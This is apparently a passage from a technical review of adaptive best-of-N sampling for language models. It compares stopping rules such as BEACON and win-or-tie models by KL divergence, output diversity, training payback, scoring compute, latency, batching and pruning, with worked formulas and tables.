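An appendix to the BEACON paper discusses diversity, but only among BEACON's own candidates. It labels five example prompts as having low, medium or high diversity without giving a metric, and the labels largely follow the number of candidates. The two prompts where BEACON stops after three candidates, "What is 2 + 2?" and a request for a proof of Fermat's last theorem, get a low label. A prompt with five candidates gets a medium label, and the two where BEACON samples longest get high ones. Three failed proofs could be completely different from one another, so the labels are weak evidence of how much the text varies. None of the examples uses a trained stopping model, so they can't support the warning.

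In their recommended settings, Wan and colleagues assume that drawing more candidates increases diversity. For creative writing with a model of up to 7 billion parameters, they list diversity as the main aim and suggest a cost parameter of 0.08, slightly below the default, with an average of 9.6 candidates. BEACON then has more candidates to choose from, but it returns only the highest-scoring one, so a user who repeats the prompt would probably see less variety than with fewer draws.

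In tests on reasoning, maths and code, *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) found that more varied candidates improved best-of-N under a wide range of conditions, but did not help majority voting. Best-of-N needs only one good candidate, while a vote needs the right answer to be the most common.

### How far each rule moves the output

Researchers often measure how much selection changes a model's output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Let π(y) be the probability that the language model writes answer y, and q(y) the probability that the whole system returns it. The divergence is

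Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/π(y)).

The logarithm compares how likely the system is to return an answer with how likely the model is to write it, and the sum averages this over the returned answers. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing. If selection removes the worse half of the model's output and doubles the probability of everything else, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose that a rule draws answers until one falls in the top fraction p by reward, with continuous rewards and no limit on the number of draws. To return a particular answer y from that top fraction, the system must first reject some number of answers, each with probability 1 − p, and then draw y. Adding up the possibilities gives

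q(y) = π(y)[1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = π(y)/p.

Every acceptable answer becomes 1/p times as likely, so the log of that ratio is the same for all of them and the divergence is ln(1/p). The rule takes 1/p draws on average and returns answers with a mean percentile of 1 − p/2. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the same results for this rule, which it calls rewind-and-repeat.

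With best-of-N and continuous rewards, an answer at percentile u becomes Nu^(N−1) times as likely, and the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound for language models, because they have a finite number of possible answers, though several earlier papers used it as an exact value. The bound is close when each answer is improbable. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the same bound.

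The table shows the KL divergence under each rule, with the mean reward percentile in brackets.

| Mean draws | Stop at threshold | Best-of-N, same number of draws | Best-of-N, same mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 (0.75) | 0.19 (0.67) | N = 3: 0.43 (0.75) |
| 5 | 1.61 (0.90) | 0.81 (0.83) | N = 9: 1.31 (0.90) |
| 10 | 2.30 (0.95) | 1.40 (0.91) | N = 19: 2.00 (0.95) |

A threshold rule that accepts the first answer in the top fifth takes five draws on average. It moves the output distribution twice as far from the base model's as best-of-5 does, measured by KL divergence, partly because its answers score higher. Best-of-9 matches its average score but moves the distribution less, and 13% of its answers come from outside the top fifth, which the threshold rule never accepts. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-N gets more reward for a given KL divergence, while the threshold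 rule gets more for a given amount of compute.

The derivation requires only a cutoff, so this difference arises even without a trained stopping model and is the same whether a reward model or a fine-tuned generator applies the cutoff. As Jacobson and colleagues point out, BEACON, LAND and the rules of Kalayci and colleagues and Manvi and colleagues all stop once some signal passes a threshold. The formula is only approximate for these systems, because some of their thresholds shift during sampling and most of the systems limit the number of draws. With a limit of 16 draws, the divergence of 1.61 in the table would fall to 1.49.

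Damani and colleagues' predictor fixes N for each prompt before sampling, so the best-of-N formula applies. It should therefore shift the output distribution less than a threshold rule such as BEACON does with the same number of draws on a prompt.

### Distance and repetition

KL divergence measures distance from the original model, not loss of diversity. Beirami and colleagues describe a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. With enough draws, best-of-N almost always returns the better one, so nearly all the variety is lost. Yet the divergence is only 0.69, less than half that of a threshold rule that may still return thousands of different answers.

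Selection can increase variety. Suppose a model refuses a harmless request for a story 90% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise writes a new story. If a rule rejects the refusals, the output distribution diverges from the model's original one by ln 10, or about 2.30, but users get a different story every time.

The chance that two runs return the same answer is a more direct measure of diversity. Suppose a model has 100 equally likely answers to a prompt, all with different rewards. Two single draws match 1% of the time. Two runs match 2.8% of the time with best-of-5, 4.8% with best-of-9, and 5% with a threshold rule that stops at any of the top 20 answers. The threshold rule and best-of-9 have the same mean reward percentile, and the threshold rule produces repeats only slightly more often, despite its larger KL divergence.

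On easy prompts, early stopping can preserve variety that a fixed N would remove. If all of a model's answers tie, an accurate win-or-tie model accepts the first one. A system that samples at the usual temperature then returns each answer as often as the model generates it. Best-of-16 picks the highest-scoring candidate even when the score differences are trivial, and its divergence can reach 1.84.

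### First answers at temperature zero

The system from Manvi and colleagues loses this advantage because it generates its first candidate at temperature zero, a choice unrelated to training the stopping model. When sampling stops after that candidate, the prompt gets the same answer on every run.

With a threshold of 0.92, sampling stopped at the first answer on about nine in ten GSM8K problems. The published averages for candidates and batches imply that, allowing for rounding, it stopped there on at least 65% of problems with a threshold of 0.96 and at least 38% with 0.98.

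Repeating the same answer does no harm on a school maths problem if the answer is right. With bakery names or poems, it would remove all variety wherever the system accepted the first candidate. The KL divergence would also be far larger than any in the table. A system that always returns the same answer y has a divergence of ln(1/π(y)), which is 10.5 for an answer of 100 tokens that each have a probability of 0.9 under the model.

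An operator could keep the trained stopping model but drop the temperature schedule, sampling the first answer at an ordinary temperature. On GSM8K, removing the schedule hardly changed accuracy at thresholds of 0.96 and above, but lowered it at 0.92. Manvi and colleagues report no measure of diversity with or without the schedule.

### Preference data over seven rounds

A loss of variety could matter more in training data, because each round of training affects the answers available for the next. Wan and colleagues tested BEACON for generating training data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

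One BEACON experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B over seven rounds, using prompts from the 7,500 training problems in MATH. In each round, the model generated several answers per problem and was then trained on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each problem. One version drew 16 answers per problem, while the other let BEACON stop after anywhere from 3 to 16. The two versions reached comparable accuracy on MATH500, and BEACON's average number of answers fell over the rounds.

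BEACON ranked answers by rewards adjusted for correctness, while the fixed version used the raw rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stopping early. Better rankings could have made up for any harm from drawing fewer answers.

Wan and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and do not report whether the answers became less diverse. They attribute the falling number of draws to the model becoming more consistent. BEACON stops sooner when rewards vary less, but rewards could vary less either because the model solved more problems reliably or because its answers had become nearly identical.

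Early stopping may preserve variety in this kind of data. Each problem supplies one pair, however many answers the system draws. The KL divergence from the model's ordinary output is at most 0.43 for the best of three answers and 1.84 for the best of 16, so stopping early should keep the preferred answers closer to the model's full range. The disadvantage is less contrast within each pair. The average gap in percentile between the best and worst answers is 0.50 with three draws and 0.88 with 16.

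### Measuring diversity directly

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which studies detectable statistical signals embedded in generated text, includes a small diversity measurement for ordinary best-of-N. The measure is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words across all outputs in an evaluation set. For Llama 3.1 8B, going from one answer to best-of-2 raised this ratio from 0.1000 to 0.1034 with one watermark and from 0.1025 to 0.1056 with another.

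These figures show no loss of vocabulary, but best-of-2 changes the output very little, with a KL divergence of at most 0.19. Shorter answers could also raise the ratio, because longer texts repeat common words more often. More importantly, the ratio pools answers to different prompts, so it could stay high even if the model gave the same answer each time it received a given prompt.

A decisive test would run each complete system many times on the same prompts. Fifty runs give 1,225 pairs of returned answers per prompt, and researchers could record the share of pairs that match in meaning. They would test BEACON, fixed best-of-N, and the win-or-tie model with and without its temperature schedule, using single answers from the language model as a baseline. They should compare the systems at the same average number of draws and again at the same answer quality, since a system that returns better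 answers will often return less varied ones.

Most of the prompts should be open-ended, because variety matters most there. On maths problems, researchers should count different correct solutions separately from different mistakes, since less variety among the mistakes may be an improvement.

Recording the number of draws would also give an estimate of KL divergence without needing the probability of any answer. Beirami and colleagues prove that if a rule with a fixed threshold stops after M draws, the average of the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) over runs equals the divergence in expectation. Runs that stop after one, three and six draws would contribute 0, 1.5 and 2.28 to that average. The estimate would be approximate for BEACON, because its threshold changes and it limits the number of draws.

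For training data, researchers would repeat the DPO experiment with the same rewards for both versions and run the repeated-prompt test on each model after every round. If BEACON drew fewer answers while the model's correct solutions stayed as varied, the model would have become more reliable without losing variety. If the correct solutions also became more alike, researchers could compare the two versions to see whether early stopping or DPO itself was responsible.

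## Whether the savings survive training cost and latency

Most tests of adaptive best-of-N measure efficiency by the number of candidates per prompt. This count leaves out the answers developers generate to train or tune a stopping method, the compute needed for scoring, and the time users wait between draws. A system can halve its candidates and still use more compute overall, or take several times as long to reply.

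### How soon training pays for itself

Damani and colleagues generated 128 answers to each of 15,000 problems to train their maths predictor, or 1.92 million answers in all. If the predictor saves eight answers per query, it takes 240,000 queries to save that many. Generating 128 answers to each of the 2,000 validation problems as well would raise the figure to 272,000 queries.

The reported reduction of 25–50% saves eight candidates per query only if the operator would otherwise draw between 16 and 32. An operator who would otherwise draw eight saves only two to four per query and needs 480,000 to 960,000 queries to offset training. The chat predictor needed only 400,000 training replies, but it saved at most 10% of candidates. With a fixed N of 8, that is at most 0.8 candidates per query, so offsetting training takes at least 500,000 queries. At the bottom of the reported range, the predictor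 saves nothing and never offsets its training.

A service with 10,000 queries a day reaches the break-even point of 240,000 queries in 24 days, while one with 1,000 a day needs eight months. If the operator replaces the generator every 90 days and retrains the predictor each time, the service needs about 2,700 queries a day to break even.

The win-or-tie model needs much less data because it uses only two answers per prompt. If Manvi and colleagues used all 50,000 of the prompts they describe, they generated 100,000 answers. Saving eight candidates per query would offset that after 12,500 queries. On GSM8K, their rule matched a fixed N of 8 with 2.2 candidates, a saving of 5.8 per query, so offsetting the 100,000 answers would take about 17,000 queries.

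Training-free rules also need some data. Wan and colleagues recommend using best-of-32 runs to tune BEACON's cost parameter, and Jacobson and colleagues fitted their percentile regression to 960 scored answers for each of 50 prompts. The table compares the methods at the same saving per query, although their actual savings differ.

| Method | Answers generated in advance | Queries needed to repay them at 8 saved per query |
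|---|---|---|
| Maths predictor, Damani and colleagues | 1,920,000 | 240,000 |
| Win-or-tie model, Manvi and colleagues | 100,000 | 12,500 |
| Percentile regression, Jacobson and colleagues | 48,000 | 6,000 |
| Cost tuning for BEACON, Wan and colleagues | 1,600–3,200 | 200–400 |

Training the maths predictor might not require so many answers. Success rates measured from 16 answers per problem would be noisier than those from 128, but still right on average. If a predictor trained on them were equally accurate, it would save as much compute as was used to build it after 30,000 queries.

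Training answers are also cheaper to generate than live ones, because no user is waiting and the operator can run large batches at quiet times. A chat service that already uses best-of-16 collects 16 scored answers to every prompt, so it could train a predictor without generating more. Reusing live answers would be harder for maths, because live questions do not come with known solutions.

Labelling takes more compute. If the automatic checker rejected half of the maths answers, rechecking the rejected ones with Llama 3.1 8B took another 960,000 model runs. Damani and colleagues prompted Llama for a one-word verdict followed by an explanation, so an operator could avoid most of the generation by stopping the reply after the first word.

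These payback times also depend on whoever runs the system benefiting from drawing fewer candidates. A provider paid per sample may earn more by drawing more candidates than the stopping rule requires, and audits for reward-based stopping are still undeveloped.

### The cost of scoring

A separate reward model has to process the prompt and every candidate from the beginning. Manvi and colleagues' generator avoids most of this work when it evaluates its own answer, because it reuses the intermediate results stored during generation. It only has to process the added question and predict one more token.

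The arithmetic needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the model's number of parameters, so BEACON's 70-billion-parameter reward model used about 23 times as much arithmetic to score an answer as the 3-billion-parameter Llama generator used to write it. The difference in running time is smaller, because a reward model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, while the generator has to produce them one after another.

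BEACON still uses less compute than best-of-32 when scoring is compute-intensive, because each candidate it skips also avoids a run of the reward model. But the compute used for scoring matters in comparisons with methods that need no reward model, such as majority voting. On maths, BEACON drew an average of 15.8 candidates with this generator. Generating and scoring them took about as much arithmetic as generating 380 unscored answers, which a majority vote could have used.

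### Why drawing one at a time is slow

A language model generates an answer one token at a time, and at each step the processor reads the model's weights from memory. One read can serve many answers, so generating eight answers together takes much less than eight times as long as generating one. A stopping rule that draws one answer at a time loses this advantage because it has to finish and score each answer before deciding whether to start another.

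In the earlier worked example, the stopping rule averaged five candidates, while a fixed batch needed nine. The stopping rule generates candidates one at a time, so if each takes 5 seconds, it takes 25 seconds on average and over 50 seconds for about one prompt in nine. The fixed batch takes only 5 seconds if all nine candidates can be generated in parallel without slowing down. Jacobson and colleagues argue that doubling the delay to halve the compute is rarely worthwhile on servers built for parallel work.

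The delay matters much less for offline work, such as generating training data, because the system can process hundreds of prompts at once. While one prompt waits for a score, the processor works on the others.

Predicting N from the prompt also avoids the delay between draws. But with the online version of Damani and colleagues' allocator, the first users have to wait while the system collects a whole batch of prompts.

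### BEACON in batches

Stopping rules can reduce the delay by drawing several candidates between decisions. Manvi and colleagues' doubling batches, for example, limit sampling to five rounds. Wan and colleagues tested BEACON with fixed batch sizes on maths problems, using Llama 3.2. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the time each batch took relative to a single draw.

| Batch size | Speed relative to single draws | Extra memory | Change in accuracy | Mean candidates | Time per batch |
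|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00× | – | – | 15.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.65× | 12% | +0.2% | 16.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.31× | 28% | +0.6% | 17.2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 2.85× | 65% | +0.8% | 19.4 | 2.3 |

BEACON ran 2.85 times as fast when it drew candidates in batches of eight instead of one at a time, but it used 65% more memory and 23% more candidates. It averaged 2.4 batches, so it would have run about 6.5 times as fast if generating a batch took no longer than generating one answer, but each batch took more than twice as long.

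Wan and colleagues attribute the rise in accuracy to requiring more candidates before each decision. The rise could also be due to chance, since even a 0.8-point rise is smaller than the standard errors in their repeated runs with Llama.

The test does not include the time for best-of-32 in a single batch, which is the obvious alternative for a live service. In the table, each extra candidate in a batch adds a little under 20% of the time for a single draw. If that pattern continued, a batch of 32 would take nearly seven times as long as a single draw. BEACON takes 5.5 times as long in batches of eight and 15.8 times as long when drawing one candidate at a time. BEACON in batches could therefore be about as fast as best-of-32 while drawing 39% fewer candidates.

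The guarantee of optimal stopping does not hold for this version. Wan and colleagues keep the original test, which compares the index with the cost of one candidate, even though continuing means generating eight. They also count completed batches instead of candidates when computing the index. A rule designed for batches would compare the gain from the whole next batch with its cost.

### Using the first batch's speed to decide on the second

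Jacobson and colleagues design such a rule for live services, with a limit of two batches. Their system draws a first batch, then decides whether to draw a second based on the first batch's rewards and how long it took to generate. A busy server, a long prompt or long answers can slow the first batch, and will probably also slow a second one drawn a few seconds later. The system can therefore estimate how long a second batch would take without any information about the server's load.

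The expected gain has a simple formula when rewards are percentiles. Let u be the percentile of the best answer so far, and M the highest percentile among N new candidates. M falls below a level m with probability m^N, so it exceeds m with probability 1 − m^N. Adding up these probabilities over all levels between u and 1 gives the expected gain:

∫ᵤ¹ (1 − m^N) dm = N/(N + 1) + u^(N+1)/(N + 1) − u.

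With N = 1, this reduces to (1 − u)²/2, the gain from a single draw in the earlier example. Four more candidates add 0.066 on average if the best answer so far is at the 80th percentile, but only 0.005 if it is at the 95th.

The system compares the expected gain from a second batch with a penalty for the extra candidates and the delay. Suppose the penalty is 0.001 per candidate and 0.005 per second of waiting. If the first batch was fast and a second batch of four candidates is predicted to take 2 seconds, the total penalty is 0.014. If it is predicted to take 16 seconds, the total is 0.084. At the 80th percentile, the second batch is worth drawing on the fast server but not on the slow one. At the 95th percentile, it is not worth drawing on either. The stopping threshold is about the 91st percentile on the fast server and the 77th on the slow one.

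The decision can also depend on the size of the second batch, which the system chooses, because a long wait is easier to justify if it brings many candidates. If the slow server could generate 31 candidates in the same 16 seconds, they would add 0.169 at the 80th percentile and cost 0.111, so the system should draw them. But if the time grows in proportion to the batch size, 31 candidates would take about two minutes, and no second batch of any size would be worth its cost.

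Other systems account for delay less flexibly. Jacobson and colleagues point out that the strategy predictor of Huang, Damani and colleagues uses each strategy's average running time in the training set, which does not change when the server is busy. They also discuss LASER, a 2026 system that relaxes its stopping threshold when load is high, but it applies to a single chain of reasoning and requires a count of the requests the server is processing.

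### Estimating the percentile

The formula depends on the true percentile of the best answer in the first batch, which the system has to estimate from a small sample. The obvious method is to fit a curve to the upper half of the first batch's rewards and read off the best answer's percentile. When the curve puts that answer near the top, this usually overestimates its percentile, so the system underestimates the gain from a second batch. Jacobson and colleagues found that with 40 candidates in each batch, this method underestimated the average gain by 49%.

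Correcting the average percentile is not enough, because the gain from more candidates does not fall linearly as the percentile rises. Suppose the best answer is equally likely to be at the 70th or the 90th percentile. Four more candidates add 0.134 in the first case and 0.018 in the second, or 0.076 on average. Using the average, the 80th percentile, gives only 0.066.

The regression therefore predicts a whole distribution for the percentile. It uses the first batch's size, several curve estimates and the spacing of the rewards to predict a mean and a variance, which define a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1. The system can then calculate the expected gain exactly. With 40 candidates in each batch, this changed the average error from −49% to +1%.

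When Jacobson and colleagues fitted the regression to data from a different language model, reward model and set of prompts, its error in predicting the gain rose by at most a tenth. They did not run the stopping policy with a transferred regression, so the effect on compute use is unknown.

### What the simulation found

The simulation drew rewards from the pools of scored chat answers that Kalayci and colleagues released. It ran 1,000 trials per prompt for each of the 24 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset. It also drew the delays at random, and a batch of 80 took 5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds.

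Jacobson and colleagues combined the two costs by expressing delay as a number of candidates. The table shows the total cost saved at the mean reward percentile of best-of-40, with negative numbers where the adaptive rule cost more. "Partly" means half the time for a batch of 80 is fixed and the rest grows with batch size. The last column shows what the rule would save if it used the exact percentiles.

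| Does time grow with batch size? | Cost of one second, in candidates | Ignoring the first batch's speed | Using its speed | Using its speed, exact percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | −0.3% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| No | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Partly | 10 | −0.5% | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| Partly | 100 | −0.1% | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| In proportion | 10 | 10.3% | 14.0% | 28.2% |
| In proportion | 100 | 9.9% | 28.2% | 39.6% |

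If the server can generate any number of answers in the same time, adaptive stopping saves almost nothing, and the operator should draw one large batch. Jacobson and colleagues expect typical servers to fall in the middle category, where the saving was 2.6%. The saving ranged from 1.5% to 3.9% across individual combinations. If one second counts as ten candidates, best-of-40 uses the equivalent of 77.5 candidates, so a 2.6% saving is only about two candidates.

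The largest savings come when time grows in proportion to batch size, as it does when a full server has to process the answers in turn. But then drawing candidates one at a time takes no longer than drawing them together, so there is no reason to use only two batches. A sequential rule with access to the exact percentiles could save nearly half the compute of best-of-40 without taking speed into account.

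These results also assume that the first batch's speed predicts the second's exactly. In a separate test, Jacobson and colleagues varied the correlation between the two speeds. When it was 0.25 or lower, a rule that assumed a perfect correlation saved less than one that ignored speed. An operator would therefore need to measure how well one batch's speed predicts the next batch's before using the speed-based rule.

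A live server could differ from the simulation in other ways. The simulated delays were independent of the rewards, but longer answers take longer to generate and can receive systematically different scores. The simulation also assumed that adaptive requests made up a small share of the traffic. If most requests used the rule, stopping early would itself reduce the load. Jacobson and colleagues disclose that AI wrote most of the simulation code and that they did not review every line, so an independent replication would be useful.

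They also warn that the rule can treat users unequally, because someone who asks a question at a busy time may get a worse answer than someone who asks the same question an hour later.

### When each batch has a setup cost

A simpler way to account for delay is to add a fixed setup cost to every batch, as Dughmi and colleagues do in their version of the Pandora's box problem. Their rule is to repeat the batch with the highest reservation value, which also determines the batch size. A batch's reservation value is the best reward so far at which drawing the batch would just break even. For example, if rewards are percentiles, each candidate costs 0.02 and each batch costs another 0.05, a batch breaks even when its expected improvement equals 0.05 plus 0.02 per candidate.

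| Batch size | Cost per batch | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.626 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.683 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.705 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.682 |

The best batch size is four. The system draws batches of four until a candidate scores above 0.705, which takes 1.3 batches, or 5.3 candidates, on average. The expected net value is also 0.705, compared with 0.8 in the earlier example without a setup cost. The best size is the same for every batch because the number of batches is unlimited. When only two batches are allowed, as in Jacobson and colleagues' rule, the best size for the second depends on the result of the first.

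Choosing a batch is harder when the operator can combine several language models. In one of Dughmi and colleagues' examples, each batch has a setup cost of 10 and each box costs 1 to open. One box has a 10% chance of containing 100 and is otherwise empty, while the other always contains 9. Opening only the first box loses 1 on average, and opening only the second loses 2. Opening both in one batch costs 12 and gives an expected best reward of 18.1, for an expected profit of 6.1. Similarly, combining a powerful but unreliable model with a weaker, dependable one could be worthwhile even when using either alone is not.

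With many kinds of box and no limit on batch size, Dughmi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to tell whether any policy makes a profit, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. They offer an approximate method for repeatable boxes. If costs are reduced to 63% of their true level, its policy is worth at least almost as much as the best policy at full cost. An operator with only a few models may not need this method, since three models and a limit of four candidates allow just 34 batches. The operator would still have to estimate the reward distributions, which the theory assumes are known, and that is the harder problem.

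### Pruning unfinished answers

Pruning, which abandons unpromising answers before they are finished, saves compute without adding rounds of waiting, because the system starts all the candidates together.

Jacobson and colleagues describe Speculative Rejection, a 2024 method that assigns reward scores to unfinished answers, uses them to estimate the final scores, and drops the lowest-scoring answers. ST-BoN, from 2025, instead compares the generator's hidden states early in each answer and keeps the answer whose states agree most with those of the others.

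Manvi and colleagues use their win-or-tie model for pruning as well as stopping. They trained it to judge unfinished answers using shortened copies of its ordinary training examples, so they did not have to generate any more data.

In one test, pruning 75% of the candidates reduced generated tokens by 56%, with very little loss of quality. The token saving is smaller because the model has to generate part of each answer before evaluating it. If all the answers would have been equally long, the model generated about a quarter of each one it abandoned.

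For best-of-16, cutting generation by 56% would save the equivalent of about nine complete answers. Stopping at a win-or-tie probability of 0.98 saved more on GSM8K, drawing an average of 3.7 candidates instead of 16. But that rule needed two rounds on average and could need five, whereas pruning needs one. Jacobson and colleagues note that the two approaches could be combined by using either Speculative Rejection or ST-BoN to prune candidates within each batch of their own method.

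The main risk is that pruning discards an answer that would have recovered from a poor start. This may happen more often with models that reason at length, since they have more opportunities to correct their mistakes. Pruning later would reduce the risk, but abandoning 75% of answers when they are half finished would save only 37.5% of the tokens.
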